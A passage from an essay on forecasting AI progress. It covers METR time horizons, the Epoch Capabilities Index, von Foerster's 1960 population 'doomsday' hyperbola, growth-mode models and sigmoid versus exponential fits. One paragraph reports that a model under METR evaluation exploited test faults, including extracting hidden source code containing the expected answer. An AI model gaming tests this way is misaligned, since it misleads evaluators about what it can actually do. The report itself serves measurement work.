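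Barry tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results, and most of them lowered the recent 50% horizons. In one experiment, he changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is shallow and stays high for longer. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply.

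The task lengths are another source of error. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimates, since an inflated estimate can place a task among them. Correcting for this would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours 40 minutes, though Barry considers the size of the correction very uncertain. Also leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower it to 5 hours 20 minutes.

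These corrections have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. Cutting the horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes 1.2 doublings, which delays the crossing by three and a half months at an 89-day doubling time and by seven and a half months at 196 days. An error that affected every model equally wouldn't change the slope. Kwa defends the method on similar grounds, arguing that the tasks span such a wide range of lengths that errors in single measurements hardly affect the long-run growth rate.

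Cheating can distort a horizon estimate even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, which would take 13 months at the fastest rate and two and a half years at the slowest. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

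### Equal multiples and equal gains

A straight line on METR's chart suggests steady progress, with each doubling about as large a step as the last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, let the data determine the relationship. They replaced the logarithm with a flexible curve f that could bend but never fall:

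log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t),

where α is the ability of each AI, while β and f are the same for all of them. In a fuller version, they also gave every task its own difficulty, so that two tasks of the same length could be easy and hard.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Both versions predicted results on tasks held back from the fit better than the straight-line version on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of this improvement in prediction came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

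This doesn't overturn METR's trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α on a suitable scale, they got almost exactly METR's published horizons. So METR's numbers seem to track ability well, even where translating them into human minutes gives the wrong figure. The steady rise on the chart is real, but it may be a rise in ability more than in the length of tasks.

The distinction matters for a threshold of 2,000 hours because nobody knows the shape of f beyond about a day, and more data on shorter tasks can't settle it. If f has another flat stretch between one week and one year, an AI that masters week-long tasks will be close to mastering year-long ones, and the crossing will come earlier than the straight line implies. If f is steep there, the crossing will come later.

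### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids human time altogether. Epoch AI builds it with the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, which gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k. If s is the model's score as a share of the maximum, then

log(s/(1 − s)) = k(C − D).

A computer searches for the values of C, D and k that best fit all the known scores at once. Educational testers use the same kind of model, from item-response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. When AI models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores link the difficulties of the two, so the scale can continue after the old benchmark saturates.

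Capability on this scale has risen roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Because the growth is linear, the wait is the distance to the threshold divided by the yearly gain. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, so the leading model would reach the threshold of 200 in early 2029 at Epoch AI's rate and in autumn 2028 at OpenAI's.

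A score of 200 doesn't correspond to any particular milestone. Adding ten points to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every k. The zero and the size of a point are therefore conventions. The scale also has no maximum and no point defined as the level of a skilled person. METR's horizon is less general, but forecasters can at least debate what it would mean for software to finish a year of work.

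Some forecasters get a threshold by converting ECI points into time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. All the doubts about what a long horizon means also apply to the converted figures.

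The ECI also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Lee calculated separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. At Epoch AI's rate of progress, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores equals about five months. The software score is probably the better guide for forecasting AI that improves its own software, though it leaves out much of what research involves.

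Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally to all these charts. To say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, one needs a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one degree on a thermometer always means the same change in temperature. He argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found supports his argument.

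A projected date can still be right despite this objection if the metric stays on its trend and the threshold corresponds to the event. But the objection weakens one common reason for trusting the trend, which is that it forms a straight line. Measuring the same abilities on a different scale could make the line curve up or down, so straightness alone is little reason to expect the trend to continue.

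### Clean tasks and real work

Critics of these forecasts often argue that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer. METR agrees that this makes them cleaner than most paid work, and reports that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Horizons also differ by field, and Kwa notes that they are similar to METR's in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

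Figures from inside AI companies now show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These are among the most detailed figures any AI company has released. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

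Naam estimates from such data that AI systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates that the horizons forecasters infer from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If performance on real work lags behind the benchmark by a factor of 33, or about five doublings, and improves at the same pace, the crossing comes 15 months later with a doubling time of 89 days and 2.7 years later with one of 196 days.

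Much of the gap may come from counting different people's hours. METR times people who are new to the project, while a company's estimates presumably assume someone who knows it. Kwa and colleagues compared the two on only a small set of METR's own programming jobs, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Dividing the gap of 33 by these factors reduces it to between 2 and 7.

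Whether models improve at the same pace on real work matters more than the size of the gap. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. Naam disputes that this holds in practice. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

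OpenAI's published figures are consistent with both views. Fitting METR's curve to each month's success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges) as the task lengths, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve gets shallower. The fit is crude because it uses only two points a month, and the 80% values lie well outside the measured range. But it is plausible that agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks and only a little better at reliably completing short ones.

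At that pace, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks would reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2030, about two years later than METR's 131-day trend gives. The 80% horizon would take decades to get there, though seven months of data can't support a projection that long. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved. If that work was harder, the success rates understate the progress.

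Some kinds of work have no measured trend. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognise.

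An intelligence explosion would require AI to do this kind of work or to find a way around it. A forecaster can allow for a constant gap between benchmarks and real work by adding doublings, but can't project an ability that AI systems don't yet show this way, because it has no starting value or doubling time. The 2,000-hour dates therefore apply to long tasks with checkable results, and the forecaster has to argue separately that AI will have judgment by then.

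## Projecting population, world output and lists of milestones

Forecasters who want a longer record than AI tests or chip prices provide have used world population, world output or lists of turning points in history. The population and output series go back thousands of years, and the lists go back billions. Over long stretches these series grew faster than exponentially, so many forecasters fitted hyperbolas to them and dated the singularity to the year in which the formula becomes infinite, though one of those dates has now passed.

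### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* that gave this date for "doomsday". In most species, they argued, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for the same food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They described the growth of a population N by

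dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants. If k is 1, a population twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. The solution is a hyperbola,

N = K/(T − t)^k,

which becomes infinite in year T. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and got k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and T = 2026.87, with a typical deviation of about 7%.

The margin of error on T was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. 13 November 2026 was von Foerster's 115th birthday, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. The paper also argued for birth control, proposing an average family of just over two children as the remedy.

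The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.3% |
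| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The formula gives a population of 62 trillion for 12 November 2026. The actual population was around 8.3 billion, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna.

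Accounts differ on when the population left the curve. Sandberg puts the break in 1970, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts it around 1993. Both can be right, because growth fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s, when the population was about an eighth above the curve, and that lead lasted until the mid-1990s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, roughly halfway to the date. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science*, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, had an accurate title, but growth had been too slow for the formula for about a decade. A forecaster who checks only whether a metric has reached its predicted level, and not its growth rate, can miss a broken trend for twenty years.

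The trend broke because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that growth peaked in the early 1960s, so von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Tiroler Tageszeitung quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who thinks the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as a universal law.

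In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was exponential at first, with a doubling time of about 2,100 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The hyperbola therefore describes less than three centuries of growth, although von Foerster and his colleagues thought two thousand years of data supported it. Yakovenko's hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030.

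### How exact was the date?

Von Foerster's team tried to show that their date was reliable by asking what earlier rulers could have predicted from the population data of their own time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of that date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These figures are margins of error, but *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) retells the example as if Charlemagne would have expected the singularity 300 years after his own time.

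Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before 2026, Elizabeth I about 430 and Napoleon about 220. Their margins are 24%, 26% and 14% of those periods. The team's own margin was ten years in 67, or 15%, so the margins shrank mostly because the date was getting closer. The margins are also measured against 2026, a date that came from the same formula. The example shows that the fit was fairly stable as data accumulated, but all four forecasters would still have been wrong.

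The data were also consistent with a date much later than 2026. *End of the world in 2026?* offers an interactive version of the model and points out that a curve with an exponent of 1.17, which reaches infinity around 2100, fits reasonably well. That date is 73 years later, far outside the stated margin of five and a half years. The margin allowed for scatter around the best-fitting curve but not for the possibility that a somewhat different curve was correct.

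Bellina and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Real populations change in steps, one birth at a time, and a hyperbola becomes infinite only because it treats growth as continuous. A version that moves in steps stays finite at every date. This is correct, but it makes little difference to a forecast with a finite threshold. With k set to 1 and growth added once a year, the 1960 formula gives about 65 billion people at the start of 2027 and 1.6 trillion five years later, so using steps delays the absurd forecast by only a few years.

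A forecaster can also test a curve by extending it into the past, about which more is known. Von Foerster's formula gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. His team said that the formula's assumptions fail that far back. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, accepted a similar result. They estimated that the functional part of the most complex genomes doubled in size every 376 million years. Extending that trend back gives a genome of one base pair 9.7 billion years ago, so they concluded that life is older than the Earth. Some biologists they cite believe that early evolution was faster than the later trend, which seems at least as likely.

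### From people to output

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) supplied a mechanism for the hyperbola. Sandberg gives his model in two equations:

Y = Y₀ × (A × L)^(1 − α)

dA/dt = B × L × A.

Here Y is world output, L is population, A is the level of technology, and Y₀, B and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. In the first equation, more people and better technology raise output, but with diminishing returns. In the second, technology improves faster when there are more people to have ideas and more existing technology to build on.

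Kremer then assumed that output per person stays at subsistence level, because any surplus feeds more people. Holding Y/L constant in the first equation makes L proportional to A^((1 − α)/α). Population then grows (1 − α)/α times as fast as technology, or twice as fast if α is a third. The growth rate of technology is B × L, so

dL/dt = B × (1 − α)/α × L².

This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. Kremer tested it against the historical record and found that the population's growth rate had been proportional to its size.

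The feedback in his model could break once people use better technology to become richer instead of more numerous, because population then stops tracking technology. Francis Heylighen, whom Sandberg discusses, argues that the acceleration can continue anyway, since parents who have fewer children invest more in each one and the children contribute more to technology. If he is right, world output should keep growing hyperbolically after population has stopped doing so.

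The record doesn't support him so far. Bellina and colleagues report that output has grown roughly as the square of population, and that its growth rate is proportional to population. Substituting the square root of output for population gives

dY/dt = ν × Y^(3/2),

where ν is a constant, and the solution rises as 1/(T − t)². An earlier fit of this kind, to output per person, became infinite in 2005. Bellina and colleagues dismiss the near match with the financial crisis of 2008 as a coincidence. The world economy has since grown by about 3% a year, which is no faster than in the late twentieth century.

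Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted a more flexible curve to population, output and financial data. They used a power of the time remaining, (T − t)^β, and let β be a complex number m + iω. In real terms this adds waves to the hyperbola, proportional to

(T − t)^m × cos(ω × ln(T − t)).

Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, each wave is shorter than the one before by the same factor, and the waves become ever more frequent as T approaches. They took the idea from physics, where some materials show such oscillations before breaking. Their date was 2052, give or take ten years. Laurent Nottale and colleagues applied a similar law to the economic crises of Western civilisation and got about 2080. Both dates deserve less confidence than the close fits suggest, because a curve with adjustable waves can follow almost any series of booms and slumps.

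### Steps instead of a hyperbola

Robin Hanson (2000), an economist at George Mason University, thought the long acceleration might consist of a few separate periods of exponential growth. He fitted three growth modes, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world output over the last two million years. According to Sandberg, the modes' doubling times were 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and a hyperbola fitted worse than a simpler version of Hanson's model.

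Growth was 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth growth mode brought a jump of similar size, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Each past changeover took less than one doubling time of the older mode, so the next would take less than about six years. Hanson dated it to the twenty-first century by assuming that every mode lasts for roughly the same number of doublings.

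Two past jumps are a small sample from which to infer a third. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because it implies growth of 11.6% a year. At the 3% of recent decades, output doubles every 23 years. If a growth mode lasts ten doublings, the industrial one lasts 63 years at the first rate and over 230 at the second. Still, Hanson's model fits the recent past better than a hyperbola does, because it allows long periods of steady growth between jumps. It also implies that forecasters would see almost no sign of the next jump in the growth figures beforehand.

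In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman returned to the hyperbola but added random shocks. Growth in each period depends on the level of output and on these shocks, whose effects carry over into later periods. The model therefore produces a range of possible futures from one starting point. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, it gave a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite.

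Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable, not as a literal forecast, and he noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted. His method improves on a single curve with a narrow margin because it allows for the possibility that history could have gone differently. But it still assumes that one rule has governed growth for twelve thousand years, and the population data show how that assumption can fail.

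### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what the economy would look like on the way to a singularity and checked whether it looks like that now. He defines the singularity as a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth caused by information technology. Whether this happens depends mainly on how easily computers and other capital can replace labour.

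The reason is simple growth accounting. If capital earns a share s of all income, output grows at about

s × (growth of capital) + (1 − s) × (growth of labour).

If capital grows 10% a year, labour stays constant and capital's share of income is one third, output grows 3.3% a year. If capital easily replaces labour, capital's share rises as it becomes more plentiful, and at a share of 90% output grows 9% a year. The faster growth then funds more capital. If capital cannot easily replace labour, capital's share falls instead and the shortage of labour limits growth.

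An approaching singularity should therefore show up in a rising capital share and in accelerating productivity. Capital's share of American income had risen, a positive result, but productivity growth had slowed. Most of the other tests were also negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even a positive result can imply a distant date. A capital share that rises by half a percentage point a year takes a century to go from 40% to 90%.

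This approach has an advantage over curve fitting because it tests the mechanism as well as the shape of past trends. Its weakness is that economic statistics respond to a technology only after businesses have adopted it widely, and Nordhaus's data predate current language models. His tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by the 2010s, but they would have missed a change that had so far happened only in research laboratories.

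### Lists of milestones

The longest records are lists of great events. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) revisits a list that Modis compiled in 2002 from thirteen sources. The list's 28 milestones, most of them clusters of events, run from the Big Bang to the internet.

To turn the list into a metric, Modis assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He also assumed that all 28 were equally important. The complexity added by a milestone is then

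ΔC = I/ΔT,

where I is the same constant for every event and ΔT is the gap to the next. The values contain no information except the dates. On this list, agriculture came 6,093 years before the wheel and writing, while modern physics came 50 years before nuclear energy and the discovery of the structure of DNA. Modern physics therefore added 122 times as much complexity as agriculture. Had Modis left nuclear energy and DNA off the list, the figure for modern physics would have fallen by almost half.

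Kurzweil plotted the shrinking gaps between milestones from the same data in *The Singularity Is Near* and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts, or fundamental changes of method, was doubling every decade. Modis drew the opposite conclusion. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve, measuring time by milestone number instead of calendar year, and found that they described the data about equally well. They differed on the last gap, between nuclear energy and the internet. The exponential implies a gap of about 29 years, but on Modis's dates it was 45. The logistic has its midpoint at the latest milestone, so change should now be slowing down.

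| Next milestone | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Each gap in the exponential column is a little under half as long as the one before. Such gaps add up to a finite total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so infinitely many milestones would have to happen by about 2022. If the gaps shrink exponentially with each milestone, then the number of milestones per year grows hyperbolically over time. Bellina and colleagues show that this number follows 2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list and 1.886/(2027 − t) for a separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov.

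Modis counts the absence of any new milestone since the internet as evidence for the logistic. He is right that the exponential has failed, because no one could name five events since 2009 as important as the discovery of DNA's structure, let alone an infinite number. But he chooses the milestones himself. If the language models of the early 2020s count as one, the 29th milestone came about ten years earlier than his logistic predicts.

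The lists also share a bias that would make history appear to accelerate even if it didn't. Sandberg warns that people remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones, have more records of them and find them more dramatic. A historian might pick one great event from 50 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 200, one from 400 and so on. The gaps between these events are 200, 100 and 50 years, each half the one before. If the gaps kept halving, the rate of events would become infinite in the year the historian was writing, so a historian who chose events this way in 1500 would have dated the singularity to 1500.

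Modis's curves hardly changed when he dropped the two oldest milestones, so his result doesn't depend on putting the formation of galaxies in the same list as the invention of writing. This check is only partial because it doesn't test the recent end of the list, where the bias is strongest and the forecast begins.

Shorter lists give forecasters even more freedom. Gerald Hawkins based a formula for "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking, on only five data points. Its steps fall in 1543, 1926, 2021 and 2045 and converge on 2053. Most decades contain an event that could be matched to a step, as ChatGPT, released in 2022, could be matched to the 2021 one. Robert Aunger, who chose his events by how societies and organisms control energy, found that the gaps between transitions had shrunk steadily. He still ruled out a singularity, because over the last century the transitions themselves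 had stopped getting shorter. He expected the next transition to begin around 2010 and last 20 to 25 years.

Some of the acceleration on these lists is surely real. Single-celled life lasted far longer than the age of farming, and population and output also sped up, in data that nobody chose for being dramatic. To separate real acceleration from the effect of remembering recent events better, a forecaster could compare lists drawn up in different centuries. The lists should all give about the same date if the acceleration is real, but later lists will give later dates if it comes from memory.

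## Choosing the shape of the curve

Modis's milestones fitted two curves about equally well, one in which growth keeps accelerating and one in which it slows. Forecasters have the same problem with any metric that is still far below any ceiling it may have.

### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

The table shows three projections of a hypothetical metric that starts at 1 and doubles, or very nearly doubles, in its first year. One projection is exponential, and the other two are logistic, with ceilings of 1,000 and 100.

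| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below the exponential is roughly the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 4% of the ceiling, it is about 4% below the exponential. Even at the inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling, it is only one doubling behind.

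A METR time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR puts the usual error at a factor of two in either direction, and more for recent models. A model exactly at the inflection point of a logistic would be only one doubling below the matching exponential trend, so it could pass for a model on that trend. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes errors in comparisons between them a bit smaller. Several low readings in a row would therefore be stronger evidence of a slowdown than a single one.

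Estimating the ceiling from the data is harder still. Suppose the forecaster knows the starting value and the initial growth rate exactly, and measures the metric in year 4. A reading of 14 implies a ceiling of 105, 15 implies 225, and 15.9 implies 2,385, while 16 implies no ceiling. One reason METR gives for not fitting logistic curves to its horizons is that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, adds that without any sign of levelling off it is "essentially impossible" to predict whether or when a plateau will come.

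### The sigmoid of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve, here a logistic) to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so if the curve is right, horizons were still growing when the paper came out, but more and more slowly.

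They also proposed a model with two components:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

Here h is the horizon, b is the ability of the base model, r is the ability added by training a model to reason step by step, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without such training, r is zero. Both b and r follow sigmoids. Because they multiply, their product can look like one long exponential if r rises quickly as b levels off. The fit put the inflection point of b at 21 November 2024 and the inflection point of r at 6 June 2026. Without another breakthrough as large as reasoning, horizons would then level off.

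Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 |
| Two components, both sigmoid | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two components, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,874.67 |

The unit is presumably minutes squared, which makes the typical error about 5 minutes for the single sigmoid and 18 for METR's exponential. The sigmoid's advantage comes largely from the choice of error measure. If a curve predicts 2 seconds for a model that scored 4 seconds, the squared error is 0.001. If it predicts 2 hours for a model that scored 4 hours, the squared error is 14,400. Both predictions are one doubling too low, but the second counts about 13 million times as much, so the fit depends mostly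 on the last few models. Squared error in logarithms gives a missed doubling the same weight everywhere on the curve.

METR's published horizons allow a rough reconstruction of the single sigmoid. With the inflection point held at 6 June 2025, the best fit has a ceiling of about three and a half hours and a mean squared error close to 27. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 16 seconds, where METR measured five minutes, and GPT-2 a horizon of about a tenth of a millisecond, where METR measured two seconds. These misses add very little to the error when horizons are measured in minutes, but they would make the fit very poor on the logarithmic scale METR used for its exponential.

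The latest few models are also the hardest to measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of late 2025, so one or two extra successes could considerably lengthen a model's measured time horizon.

The table's scores can't be used to rank the other curves either. The model with two exponential components becomes a single exponential like METR's when γ₂ is zero, so it should fit at least as well as METR's. It scores eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to pass and fail results on individual tasks and then graded it on minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data they fitted it to. They also call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than offer a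 rigorous forecast of their own.

The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives better evidence for that fragility. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, using METR's results up to GPT-5.2, and finds that four shapes for the growth of ability fit about equally well. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so early models count as much as late ones.

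| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (horizon grows exponentially) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that models from before 2023 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly curved power law. The author added those models, and the four fits remained just as close. The author also tried a fifth shape, which became infinite at a finite date. This fit returned the date the author had assumed at the start, because the data contained no information about that date.

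### The models that came next

By the time Ge and colleagues published, METR had measured a longer horizon than the reconstructed sigmoid allows. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its page in December 2025, scored almost five hours on the original tasks. That score is weak evidence against the sigmoid, because its error range extends well below the curve's ceiling. But Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16. METR measured both on its larger set of tasks, which had raised the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. An increase of that size is too small to explain a 12-hour horizon, so the single sigmoid has failed.

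The two-component model was more cautious, because it stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 before flattening. That trend reaches about six hours in July if it starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score on the original tasks. Opus 4.6 had already scored twice that in February, so both projections were too low. Even starting from the higher score on the larger task set, a seven-month doubling time doesn't reach 12 hours until October 2026.

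Another exponential forecast was also too low. *Think Fast* measured time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it projected that these horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes for that model, which was released in September 2026. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes projected for 2028.

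In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to the case for a plateau. He accepts that every exponential must level off eventually, but objects that forecasters keep expecting this to happen just as they are doing their analysis. He cites United Nations demographers, who repeatedly projected that birth rates would stop falling, and the International Energy Agency, which repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stall. Both trends continued. His leading example is Ge and colleagues, and his chart shows the next model far above their curve.

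METR's data also contain a false plateau. On the current tasks, the leading horizon stayed at about four minutes from March 2023 to April 2024, and a sigmoid fitted to those months would have put the ceiling there. Within another year, the horizon had reached an hour. On the original tasks, it rose from five minutes to nine between the first two versions of GPT-4, so the plateau itself depends on which tasks METR used.

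Alexander collects cases in which forecasters predicted a plateau too early. A collection of trends that broke would look just as persuasive, and von Foerster's population curve would belong in it. Alexander himself includes one such trend, the airspeed record, which climbed through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. His examples show that predicting a plateau without a reason is a bad habit, but not how often trends last.

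### How long should a trend last?

Alexander proposes that a forecaster who doesn't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule known as Lindy's law. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend lasts less than two more.

The 22% follows from a simple assumption. Suppose we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already past is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and a trend that has lasted T years will last at least another s years with probability

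T/(T + s).

With T = 7 and s = 2, the chance is 78%, which leaves 22%. The chance falls to one half when s equals T, so the median is seven years. Alexander calls seven years the average, but the average under this formula is infinite.

The estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. If it began in 2017, which Alexander also considers, the chance that it ends within two years falls to 18%. But he applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's trend may have changed shape recently. In a forum comment, Korenblit reports fitting a line with one bend to METR's data. The bend came in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep, though the bent line fit only slightly better than a straight one. If we count from early 2024, the trend was a little over two years old when Alexander wrote, and the chance of a change within two years rises to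 46%.

Under the rule, a trend ends when it either speeds up or levels off. The 22% is therefore the combined chance of an acceleration and a slowdown, while Alexander's opponents predict only a slowdown.

Population growth is a hard test of the rule. In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues had nearly two thousand years of data, which under the rule implied about a 1% chance of a break within 20 years. If hyperbolic growth began only around 1700, as Yakovenko found, the chance was 7%. The break came in the 1970s. This case shows that a forecaster who overestimates the age of a trend will be far too confident that it will continue, though one failure picked with hindsight can't refute a rule about probabilities.

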